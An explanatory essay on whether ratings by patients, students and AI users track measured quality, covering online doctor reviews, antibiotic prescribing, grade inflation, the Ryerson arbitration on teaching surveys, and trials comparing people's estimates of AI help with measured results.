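The main evidence for reviews comes from the same Yelp data. *How Online Reviews Influence Doctor Selection* (Chen and Lee, 2023), a summary of their later journal article, describes reviews as "highly correlated" with important measures of clinical quality. The figures in Chen's 2018 version are much more modest. This table shows the difference associated with going from one star to five.

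| Measure | Average | Five stars compared with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor has passed a specialty board's exam | 73% | +12 points |
| Eligible patients had a mammogram | 67% | +2.5 points |
| Patients with diabetes had an eye exam | 52% | +0.8 points |

If we guess that doctors' average ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.4 stars, the figure for board exams corresponds to a correlation of roughly .1. The other two are tiny. Chen adjusted the patient figures for age, sex, race, area and earlier health, but patients who seek out highly rated doctors may also be more likely to attend screening.

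Yelp reviews contain some clinical information. Chen had pairs of readers classify 1,500 reviews. Where both readers agreed, 81% of reviews described service, such as friendliness or waiting times, and 44% described clinical matters, such as diagnosis and treatment.

Emmert, Adelhardt and colleagues found some much larger correlations in Germany when they compared ratings on two websites with records from 65 practices in and around Nuremberg (*A cross-sectional study assessing the association between online ratings...*, 2015). On one site, practices that more patients would revisit had more diabetics who met their blood sugar targets, with a correlation of .48. On the other, practices with higher ratings had more eye exams for diabetics and more use of the recommended inhalers for asthma, with correlations of up to about .55.

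These figures have the same weakness as the early multisection studies of teaching. Clinical records were available for only 24 to 32 practices, so a correlation had to be at least about .35 to be significant. Emmert and colleagues also tested around 200 combinations of ratings and records. No clinical measure was significantly linked with ratings on both websites, and none of the four heart disease measures was linked with ratings on either. Emmert and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient for strong conclusions.

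Larger studies that they review found weaker links between ratings and quality. In England, nearly 17,000 online ratings of family practices correlated below .18 with every clinical measure tested, and the official survey of practices had similarly weak correlations. A study of 1,299 American doctors found only small, non-significant links between online ratings and clinical quality. The links were clearer for hospitals, where higher online ratings went with lower death rates in England and with better results on five of six outcomes in the United States.

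Reviews agree better with other patients' opinions than with clinical records. In the English study, online ratings of practices had correlations of .36 to .48 with answers to similar questions in the official survey. So although reviewers decide for themselves whether to post, they don't seem to be very different from other patients.

### Too few reviews, and too few bad ones

Official surveys have a large advantage in numbers. If every review mixes the doctor's real standing among patients with one person's mood and luck, the average of n reviews has a reliability of

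np/(1 + (n − 1)p)

where p is the share of variance in single reviews that is due to the doctor. Suppose p is .1, and a perfectly reliable rating would correlate at .15 with clinical quality. An average of 300 survey replies would then correlate at almost .15 as well. With four reviews, as for the median heart surgeon, the correlation falls to .08. Some of the near-zero results for online reviews may therefore reflect the small number of reviewers rather than worse judgement on their part.

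Many doctors still have few reviews. Zoubi, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Popular Physician-Rating Websites Provide Consistent Reviews for Academic and Community Hematology-Oncology Physicians?*, checked 210 American cancer doctors on four websites. The median doctor had 14 reviews across all four, and 30% had fewer than five. Of those with any rating, 29% had a perfect average of 5.0, so patients can't use the scores to choose among those doctors.

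Bad reviews are especially scarce. *Data Quality Issues With Physician-Rating Websites* (Mulgund, Sharman and colleagues, 2020), a review of 49 papers, describes one finding that doctors whom patients thought poor were less likely to have any ratings. If low ratings are better evidence of bad care than high ratings are of good care, the missing ratings are some of the most useful ones. Some websites also let doctors who pay for a premium subscription hide up to three negative comments, which is more than the average doctor has.

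## What happened when pay, promotion and reputation depended on ratings

Once a hospital's income or a lecturer's promotion depends on ratings, doctors and teachers have a reason to seek high ratings. Some ways of pleasing patients and students, such as prescribing unnecessary antibiotics and giving easy marks, raise ratings without improving care or teaching. There is much less evidence that professionals changed their behaviour because of ratings, and few researchers have tested whether ratings became less accurate as a result.

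### How a reward can weaken a rating

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. Suppose ratings correlate at .3 with quality, and a reward then leads professionals to try to please their clients. If they all do so equally, every rating rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. If some do it much more than others, the ranking increasingly reflects who tries hardest. If these differences double the variance of the ratings, the correlation falls to .3/√2, or about .21.

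The correlation falls further if pleasing clients takes time away from the work, and it reaches zero if professionals lose 0.3 standard deviations of quality for every standard deviation they gain in ratings this way. But rewarding ratings can also help, because a lecturer who wants better ratings may prepare better lectures.

Evidence that pleasing clients raises ratings shows only that professionals are tempted to please them. A direct test of Goodhart's law would compare how well ratings correlated with quality before and after an institution attached rewards to them. The closest evidence from teaching is that the average correlation between ratings and exam results in multisection studies fell after 1980. Teachers' careers may have depended more on ratings in the later period, but the later studies also had fewer authors with a financial interest in ratings, so the drop is weak evidence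 about the effect of rewards.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so doctors are usually right not to prescribe them. In *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction...*, Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) examined how patients rated doctors who declined to prescribe antibiotics. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study covered 8,437 visits with 85 doctors on one American platform, and 66% of the visits ended with an antibiotic. After adjustment, the odds of a five-star rating were about three times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription.

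In a later, similar study of children, parents gave five stars after 93.4% of visits with an antibiotic prescription and 80.8% of those without, so a top rating was about 1.2 times as likely when the doctor prescribed one. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) misreads an odds ratio when it reports that doctors who prescribed antibiotics were more than three times as likely to get five stars.

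*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined a company that trained its doctors to prescribe antibiotics sparingly and to explain why. The study included only bronchitis and upper respiratory infections, and excluded patients who had another condition that might justify an antibiotic.

| | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
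| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits ending with an antibiotic | 66% | 15% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 91% | 98% |
| Five stars after another drug | 86% | 96% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 73% | 92% |

In both studies, patients who got no prescription gave lower ratings than patients who got an antibiotic, but most of that gap disappeared if the patient got some other drug, such as a cough medicine. Doctors at the second company prescribed far fewer antibiotics than doctors at the first and had higher ratings overall. The training may have helped, but the companies, years and illnesses differed, and the study had no untrained comparison group.

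Kambam and colleagues doubt that such small differences matter when patients give five stars to over 95% of visits. But the differences might affect a doctor's ranking, because when most ratings are five stars, a few low ratings are enough to separate one doctor from another. Patients gave one star after 2.4% of visits without a prescription and 0.1% of visits with an antibiotic. If the prescription caused that difference, a doctor with 120 rated visits could expect about three one-star ratings if they never prescribed anything, and usually none if they always prescribed antibiotics.

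Observational studies can't establish that prescribing antibiotics raises satisfaction, because doctors who prescribe freely may also be warmer or quicker to reassure. Randomised trials are better evidence. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three that compared giving patients an antibiotic at once with asking them to wait before using a prescription. Satisfaction was 96% with the delay and 94% without it in one trial, 93% and 96% in another, and 77% and 91% in the third. Only the third difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* describes another trial, in which 76% of patients were at least very satisfied when there was an effort to reduce prescribing, compared with 63% without it.

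The penalty for not prescribing an antibiotic seems to depend on whether the patient wanted one. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of adults with coughs in several countries, found that going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one. Doctors thought 93% of patients were satisfied, close to the actual 95%, but their guesses about individual patients were barely better than chance. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to keep patients satisfied may therefore often give them to people who would have been satisfied anyway.

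### Refused requests

Patients ask for many things besides antibiotics. *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (Jerant, Fenton and colleagues, 2018) surveyed patients after 1,319 visits to family doctors in California. Some of the same researchers had earlier linked satisfaction with higher mortality. Patients made 1,691 requests, and doctors granted 85% of them.

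Patients who were refused a referral, or a new drug other than a painkiller or antibiotic, rated the doctor about 20 percentile points lower than patients whose request the doctor granted. The difference was 11 points for pain medication and 9 for laboratory tests. The study found no clear difference for antibiotics, but only 107 visits included a request for one.

The effects on individual patients' ratings are large, but doctors refused only about one request for every five visits. Even if every refusal lowered a patient's rating by 20 points, a doctor who started granting everything would raise their average by only about 4 points. The study also doesn't establish that refusals caused the low ratings. Patients may make more unreasonable requests of doctors they already distrust, and a doctor who refuses may explain badly. The researchers didn't judge which requests were medically justified,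 so some of the unhappy patients may have been right to ask.

Like the telemedicine studies, this one shows that doctors had an incentive to grant requests, but not that the incentive changed what they did. They may have granted 85% of requests because most were sensible.

### Better malaria care and less satisfied patients

An experiment in Mali came closer to testing whether patients reward better medicine. At public clinics in and around Bamako, the capital, around 60% of patients without malaria were leaving with a prescription for malaria drugs. A rapid blood test was accurate and usually free, but staff believed it missed nearly half of mild cases. In *Do Patients Value High-Quality Medical Care?*, Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner (2024) paired 58 clinics and randomly chose one in each pair for extra training on the test's accuracy and the dangers of unnecessary treatment. Staff at all the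 clinics had already received basic training in the official guidelines.

Over the next two months, researchers visited patients at home a day or two after their appointment, tested them for malaria and asked what they thought of their care. In clinics with basic training, 41% to 44% of patients had received the right malaria treatment, meaning drugs if they had the disease and none if they didn't. The extra training raised this by 7 to 13 percentage points. It also lowered patient satisfaction by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a median patient to about the 46th percentile.

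The drop in satisfaction came from the patients, about half of the total, who had been wrong about whether they had malaria. Those who had guessed right were no less satisfied. The training did not detectably change how long consultations lasted or how well staff explained the diagnosis, so worse manners probably don't explain the drop.

Several of the questions asked whether staff should have done more tests or given a different treatment, so the drop partly reflects disagreement with the prescription rather than a general dislike of the clinic. A clinic whose funding depended on the answers would still lose money for improving its care.

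Lopez and colleagues also tried to persuade patients of the importance of testing with a seven-minute video in the waiting room. The video did not raise satisfaction, and patients were 6 percentage points less likely to have a malaria test on days when the clinic showed it.

The staff had no ratings to protect, so this trial can't show whether they would have resumed overprescribing to please patients. A companion experiment, *Does Patient Demand Contribute to the Overuse of Prescription Drugs?* (Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner, 2019), suggests that they might. It offered free tablets for mild malaria at 60 clinics. On some days each patient received a voucher, and on others only the doctor had the vouchers and decided whether to mention them. The price was the same either way, so any difference had to come from what patients knew.

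When patients had the vouchers, doctors were 4 percentage points more likely to prescribe malaria drugs, and patients were 6 points more likely to buy them. The extra purchases came entirely from patients with the fewest symptoms. Nobody was rating the doctors, but they gave way to patients who wanted treatment because they wished to avoid an argument or a long explanation. Ratings would presumably add to that pressure, but the experiment did not test this.

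### Whether payment for patient experience harmed care

In *Impact of Patient Satisfaction Ratings on Physicians and Clinical Care* (2014), Zgierska, Rabago and Miller surveyed 155 American doctors, and almost half believed that pressure for better scores promoted inappropriate care, such as unnecessary antibiotics, opioids and tests. Doctors who resent ratings were probably more likely to answer, and doctors could believe this without having given inappropriate care themselves.

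Opioid prescribing became the most contentious case. HCAHPS, the American hospital survey, asked patients how well staff had controlled their pain, and critics argued that this encouraged hospitals to prescribe addictive painkillers. In 2016 Medicare decided to stop counting the pain questions towards hospital payments. It said it was removing a perceived incentive, not responding to proof of harm. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2017) compared opioid prescriptions after surgery with survey scores for pain control at 47 Michigan hospitals and found no link. Some hospitals may still have prescribed more because they believed it would raise their scores.

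Medicare's payment scheme also allows a broader test, because it began on a known date and left out some hospitals. *Association Between the Value-Based Purchasing Pay for Performance Program and Patient Mortality in US Hospitals* (Figueroa, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2016) compared death rates within 30 days of admission at participating and non-participating hospitals, before and after the scheme began, and found no detectable effect. If paying for patient experience had led hospitals to neglect treatment on a large scale, deaths should have risen.

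But the scheme also rewards clinical results, so a benefit from one part could have hidden harm from another. *Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly* (Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that the payments led to meaningful gains in survey scores. Medicare holds back 2% of hospitals' payments to fund the scheme, and the survey makes up a quarter of the score, so only about half a percent of those payments depends on patients' answers. If that was too little to improve the ratings, it is unlikely to have corrupted them. These studies are good evidence that Medicare's scheme was safe, but much weaker evidence about a hospital that ties a large bonus to each doctor's own score.

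### Easy marks and grade inflation

Lecturers often have more at stake than doctors, since a few tenths of a point on a questionnaire can affect whether they get a permanent job. They also have an unusual advantage, because they grade the people who rate them.

Few dispute that students who expect higher grades give higher ratings. One explanation is that students learn more from good teachers, and so expect higher grades and give higher ratings. Another is that students reward generous marking. John Centra, whose employer sold a rating form, studied more than 50,000 courses in *Will Teachers Receive Higher Student Evaluations by Giving Higher Grades and Less Course Work?* (2003). He found that expected grades made little difference to ratings after he adjusted for how much students said they had learned. But students reported their learning on the same form as their ratings. If expecting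 a good grade makes students feel both that they learned a lot and that the teacher was excellent, this adjustment would remove the effect of generous marking along with the effect of learning.

Workload helps to distinguish the explanations, because if high grades came from teachers who inspired their students, those students should have worked at least as hard as others. Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), in *No Pain, No Gain?*, found that courses at the University of Washington with higher expected grades had lighter workloads. *Degrading the Grade* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Babcock, which found that students in the same course with the same instructor studied about half as much when the class expected an A as when it expected a C.

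Experiments that changed the grade but not the teaching give more direct evidence. In 1972 David Holmes took students who had earned and expected an A or B and gave some of them a grade one step lower. Those students rated their instructor lower than classmates who got the grade they had earned. This shows that disappointment lowers ratings, but it doesn't directly show that generous grading raises them.

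A similar effect appeared on a larger scale when Wellesley College capped average grades in most courses at B+. Departments in the humanities and most social sciences had to mark harder, while economics and the sciences already met the limit. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) found that professors' ratings fell in the departments that had to change, compared with the others. Because the college imposed the harder marking, the drop is difficult to blame on worse teaching. It is good evidence that marks themselves affect ratings, although resentment of the new rule may have made the effect larger.

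The social psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe (2016) argues in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* that tying lecturers' careers to student ratings contributes to grade inflation, the tendency for the same work to earn higher grades over time. Lecturers know that students prefer easy courses, so they mark generously and ask for less work. Students then choose the generous lecturers, and the others have to become more lenient too.

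Each step is plausible, but there is little evidence that lecturers inflate grades because of ratings. Grades have certainly risen. *Assessments in Education* (2022) describes a study of grades at Clemson University in South Carolina between 1982 and 2001. About a quarter of the rise came from students moving into subjects with more lenient marking, and another quarter came from better students. The data could not explain almost half of the rise, which suggests that marking within subjects became more lenient. The study does not show whether student ratings were the reason.

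Lecturers have other motives too. *Degrading the Grade*, which presents a mathematical model, assumes that generous markers get better ratings but adds that they may attract more students. Careful marking also takes effort. In the model, the cost of grading is proportional to

g(1 − g)

where g is the share of the class that gets an A. The cost is highest when the lecturer has to divide the class in half and zero when everyone gets an A. If these motives matter, grades would continue to rise at a university that abolished ratings.

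Generous grading may not always harm students. The Naval Academy study found that it considerably worsened their later results. But *Degrading the Grade* cites a 2025 study by McKenzie and Allensworth which found that, among equally effective teachers, more lenient grading slightly improved students' later outcomes. The case against rewarding leniency is stronger where a course prepares students for a harder one.

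### Gender and other biases

A rating can also be unfair to people who do nothing to influence it. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness* (2016), Anne Boring, Kellie Ottoboni and Philip Stark analysed 23,001 ratings of 379 instructors in compulsory first-year courses at a French university. Male instructors got higher ratings than female instructors (a correlation of .09), although the men's students did slightly worse, if anything, in the final exam. The correlation between ratings and exam results was only .04.

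An instructor's gender predicted the ratings better than students' exam results did, which is awkward for a university that bases pay on ratings. Both correlations are weak, however, and the .09 for gender amounts to a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation in ratings. In France, the gap came mainly from male students' ratings.

Boring, Ottoboni and Stark also reanalysed an American experiment in which a man and a woman each taught two groups of an online course, one under their own name and one under the other's. The students never saw their teachers. All the students got their marked work back at the same time, but they rated teachers using the man's name 0.8 points higher out of 5 for promptness. Only 43 students filled in the form, and the difference in the overall score, about half a point, was not statistically significant. The promptness result is still troubling because it suggests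 that bias can affect even questions that students are well placed to answer.

The researchers concluded that universities can't correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment, because the bias varied with the subject and the students' gender. A university could add a fifth of a standard deviation to every woman's score and still treat many instructors unfairly.

### The Ryerson arbitration

An arbitrator in Canada considered these arguments in 2018. The faculty association at Ryerson University in Toronto had objected to the use of student surveys since 2003 and filed a formal grievance in 2009, according to Farr (2018), in *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*. According to *Student Opinion Surveys* (2019), a summary by AUNBT, a faculty union in New Brunswick, both sides wanted evidence of high-quality teaching for promotion and tenure, and both thought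 surveys were a valuable source of information about students' experience. They disagreed about using the surveys to judge how well somebody taught.

The evidence came from separate reports that the Ontario Confederation of University Faculty Associations (OCUFA) commissioned from Philip Stark and Richard Freishtat, who had written the 2014 critique of course evaluations. According to OCUFA's *Significant arbitration decision on use of student questionnaires for teaching evaluation*, they argued that ratings vary with a teacher's race, gender, accent, age and looks, and with the size and subject of the class. They also called average ratings meaningless and said that comparing them with a department's average makes matters worse.

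The arbitrator, William Kaplan, accepted this evidence. APUO, the professors' association at the University of Ottawa, quotes his finding that the surveys are "imperfect at best, and downright biased and unreliable at worst" as a measure of teaching effectiveness. StFXAUT's *Student Evaluations* (2018) reproduces a passage in which he conceded that measuring teaching effectiveness precisely is probably impossible, but said the difficulty could not justify relying too heavily on a flawed tool.

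Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018), published under the name Ryerson took later, sets out what Kaplan ordered:

- The university could no longer use survey results to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure.
- It had to drop the question on whether the teacher was effective overall, and replace its numbered scale with letters.
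- It had to report how many students chose each answer, along with the response rate.
- It had to teach deans and committees about the surveys' biases.
- Until the two sides agreed on a substitute, it had to stop using the online survey for probationary staff, except in online courses.

Letters contain the same information as numbers, but they make it harder for a committee to calculate an average and rank people by it.

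Kaplan allowed committees to consider survey results for tenure and promotion as evidence of students' experience, but not to draw any conclusions from them about teaching effectiveness. Reports of the award often left out this distinction. The subheading of Farr's article says that universities can't use student evaluations for tenure and promotion decisions, while StFXAUT, another faculty union, told its members that the evaluations could be one source of evidence on teaching effectiveness, though not the main one.

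He described students' experience only in general terms, and the university then drew up its own list of what the surveys could assess. Some items are things students can observe, such as whether the teacher was available and gave timely feedback, and whether classes covered the syllabus. Others, such as whether assignments improved students' understanding, are harder to separate from effectiveness. The Harvard physics students got a question of that kind wrong when they compared two classes. The university acknowledged that the faculty association interpreted the award differently. The association's president told The Eyeopener, a student newspaper, that its members were disappointed that the surveys would continue at all.

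An award of this kind binds only the two parties, and it is one arbitrator's judgement of the evidence presented, not a new scientific finding. Researchers had been comparing ratings with exam results since at least 1953, and for decades most of them reached conclusions favourable to the ratings. Sophie Quigley, the professor who filed the grievance, was mistaken when she told Farr that studies of the surveys had not existed fifteen years earlier.

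### Reforms since 2017, and what replaces the ratings

The University of Ottawa had lost a similar dispute before Ryerson did. In July 2017, according to APUO's *Collective Agreement* page, another arbitrator barred it from using data from its new online evaluations in decisions about professors' careers. The arbitrator based that ruling on the wording of the staff contract. The same year FAUW (2017), the faculty association at the University of Waterloo, asked its university to stop using survey data to judge teaching for merit and promotion, and to drop the misleading name "course evaluation". By 2024, Waterloo's survey was called the Student Course Perception Survey (Buffone, Padda and Becker, 2024, *Qualitative Analysis of Student Course Perception Survey's Open-Ended Comments*).

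Lorinc reports in an article for the Canadian Association of University Teachers that new members of hiring and tenure committees at the University of Lethbridge in Alberta receive a copy of Kaplan's ruling as training material. The president of the university's faculty association says this has changed the culture there. At Ryerson, now Toronto Metropolitan University, the two sides had written the ban and the limit on online surveys into the agreement and were still working on the rest, according to the *Memorandum of Understanding* in a later staff contract.

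American universities have made similar changes without an arbitrator. In 2018 the University of Southern California stopped relying on student ratings to measure teaching in promotion decisions, and the University of Oregon soon replaced its numerical ratings with questions about students' experience. In 2019 the American Sociological Association recommended presenting the questionnaires as a chance for students to give feedback rather than as a rating of effectiveness.

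Kaplan expected peer reviews and detailed teaching portfolios to take over as measures of effectiveness. In the comments under Farr's article, a reader, Jim Clark, asks for evidence that these methods are any more valid than student ratings, and points out that a colleague sees a few classes while students attend for a whole term. Keith Kinder, a former head of department, recalls in another comment that senior staff sent to observe younger colleagues had no idea what to look for, and that untrained observers often judged teachers by how closely the teachers resembled them.

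Neither comment is research, but nobody in the Ryerson dispute seems to have answered Clark's question. Lecturers assemble their own portfolios, and colleagues who review one another may trade favours, so rewards could distort these measures as well. To find out whether portfolios and peer reviews are better measures, a university would have to compare them with students' later results, as researchers have done with ratings.

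## Users' ratings of AI help compared with measured results

AI companies collect ratings from far more people than any university or hospital does. A user rating is a judgement of an AI system by someone using it, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a reply to a survey. A few experiments have recorded people's opinions of an AI system's help and measured its actual effect. People often overestimated the benefit, and participants in one trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People did better on questions they could answer from their own experience, such as which tasks would take longest.

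These experiments used AI systems from 2023 to 2025, which are much weaker than today's. The results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they are useful evidence of whether people can tell how much AI has helped them.

### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The 16 programmers in the trial contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and help to write, and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

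Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. The trial covered 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

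| | Change in time per task with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | -39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | -38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | -24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | -20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

A job that would have taken the programmers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but afterward they believed it had taken about 80. With only 16 programmers in the study, the true slowdown could be very small, but a 20% saving is far outside the confidence interval.

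The measured times also came from the programmers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so the trial doesn't show that people can't keep track of time. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the programmers couldn't see how long a task would have taken the other way. The researchers could estimate this by comparing many tasks randomly assigned to the two groups.

The programmers knew their own projects well enough to predict fairly accurately which tasks would be long, even though they were wrong about the effect of AI. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at .64 when they could use AI and .59 when they couldn't. At those values, of two tasks, the one they expected to take longer did so about 70% of the time.

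Months of experience barely changed the programmers' estimate of how much AI helped. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and later reported that it had saved 20%. Perhaps they kept their original opinion, or perhaps AI made the work easier without making it faster. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the rest writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output, and doing nothing visible, with this last category slightly more common than without AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort.

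If people judge time partly by effort, an easy hour may seem shorter than a hard one. The Harvard physics students may have made a related mistake when they thought a smooth lecture had taught them more. This explanation is tentative, because Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether their programmers had accepted slower work because it was easier. If it is right, the programmers had a sensible reason to like the tool and keep using it, but that they did so was not evidence that it saved time.

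The slowdown itself may not apply to most programming. The developers already knew their code well, so they had little to learn from AI, and the projects averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small, new projects.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out several steps on their own. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The 18% saving is close to what the original group had wrongly reported after the earlier trial. But both intervals include zero, and METR considers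 the results unreliable.

The main problem was that people who liked AI avoided the trial. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

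METR believes the true saving was probably larger than its estimate, which could happen if programmers held back the tasks where AI would save them the most time. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks they submit but would save 50% on those they hold back. If the held-back tasks make up a fifth of their work, the overall saving is about 13%.

This argument assumes that programmers know which tasks AI would shorten most, although the first trial showed that their beliefs about AI could be badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives the assumption some support. AI saved about 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. With intervals as wide as METR's, some of that difference could be chance. But people may well be able to tell where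 a tool helps more even if they misjudge how much it helps.

### Surveys of time saved

Survey respondents who estimate how much time AI saves them are making the same comparison that the programmers got wrong. A scientist who works 40 hours a week might say that AI saves another seven. That would be about 15% of the 47 hours the work would take without AI, a smaller saving than the programmers imagined in 2025. The scientist may be right, but the estimate alone can't establish that.

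METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would cut the time for a task by two-thirds. The largest time saving within the confidence intervals from METR's second trial was 38%. The comparison is loose, because the trial began earlier, involved different people and probably missed the tasks where AI helped most.

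The survey also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, because gains in speed can exaggerate the benefit. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but if the chart hardly matters to the project, the researcher would never have spent a week on it. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR asked. METR had designed two of the questions to produce roughly the same answer, but they didn't, so the size of the reported benefit depends partly on the wording of the question.

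Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect. The same uncertainty applies to the Harvard students who heard a talk warning them about fluent lectures.

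The survey respondents were also not a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who enjoy using AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

METR points out that surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments are older and tested weaker systems. It knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that asked people for an estimate and measured the same quantity for those people. The typical size of the exaggeration is therefore unknown.

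### Better practice and no better exams

Students who learn with AI can do well while the AI is helping and badly afterwards. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers.

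During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others could use GPT Base, an ordinary chat window for GPT-4, the model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Its instructions also included correct solutions and common mistakes, which teachers had supplied.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
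| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| Pupils' view of how they did in the exam, compared with no AI | | No clear difference | Better |
| Extra exam time they would give up to have AI help | | 2.2 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

Pupils with GPT Base often just asked for the answer, although the model got it right only about half the time. They scored 17% lower on the exam than pupils without AI. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made practically no difference to exam scores. The published version's title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describes the result more exactly.

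After each exam, the pupils said how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. Bastani and colleagues report that pupils with GPT Base didn't notice they had done worse. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because pupils could judge their own results only roughly. Grades from the previous year predicted actual exam scores about twice as strongly as they predicted how well pupils thought they had done. If self-ratings tracked the effect of GPT Base equally weakly, the real drop of about 0.19 standard deviations would lower them by only about 0.1. The interval for GPT Base's effect on self-ratings runs from about -0.17 to 0.13, which includes a drop of that size, so the pupils may have noticed the drop as well as they noticed other differences.

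The result for GPT Tutor is better evidence that pupils misjudged their performance. Pupils who used it rated their exam performance about 0.13 standard deviations higher than pupils without AI did (interval 0.02 to 0.24), but their scores were no better. They also rated the practice sessions as more useful. They had solved many more problems than usual in practice, so it would be natural for them to expect the exam to go well too.

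The ratings still put the two AI systems in the right order. On every question about learning, performance and the value of practice, the average answer was more favourable for GPT Tutor than for GPT Base, and exam scores were also higher for GPT Tutor. A school could have used the questionnaires to choose between the two systems, but would have gone wrong if it had used them to decide whether either system taught more than a textbook.

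Rojas et al. (2025) found a similar mismatch in ordinary university course evaluations. They gave one section of a course structured access to AI. Its evaluations were consistently higher than those for teaching without AI, but its exam scores were not. Other differences between the classes could have affected the evaluations. If the access to AI was responsible, a lecturer could raise their ratings by introducing it, without students learning any more of what the exam tests.

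### Students who judged the effect about right

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI improved learning, and that students with access to it estimated the gain fairly accurately. They randomly assigned 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, with or without access to AI. Students had up to 35 minutes to read about the topic and write an essay. The AI group had ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, and about two-thirds of the group used AI.

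All the students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later. Access to AI raised scores by 6.7 percentage points on the first test and 5.1 on the second. Cheating was more common in the AI group and explains some of the first gain, but the researchers estimate that it explains at most about a third.

After the second test, students estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. They also made the same two estimates for other students.

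| Effect of AI on the second test | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Measured | 5.1 |
| On their own score, according to students with access to AI | 3.8 |
| On their own score, according to students without access | 25.2 |
| On other students' scores, according to those with access | 10.6 |
| On other students' scores, according to those without access | 14.1 |

Students without access to AI had to imagine how much it would have helped them, and they overestimated the benefit about fivefold. Those with access had studied with AI and then tried to answer questions without it, so they had some idea of how much they had retained. The programmers never had a comparable test, which may be why experience with AI corrected the students' estimates but not the programmers'.

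The 3.8 points could also be partly luck. The measured effect is imprecise, with an interval from about half a point to nearly ten. More students with access to AI than without it said it had made no difference. Someone with no idea of the effect might also say zero, and would be nearly right because the true effect is small. The same students thought AI had helped others by more than 10 points, which is odd if they had learned from experience how much it usually helps.

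The groups of students that gained most from AI also thought they had gained most, which is better evidence that students knew something about their gains. Like the results for the programmers' tasks and the two mathematics tutors, this suggests that people are better at judging where AI helps most than how much it helps.

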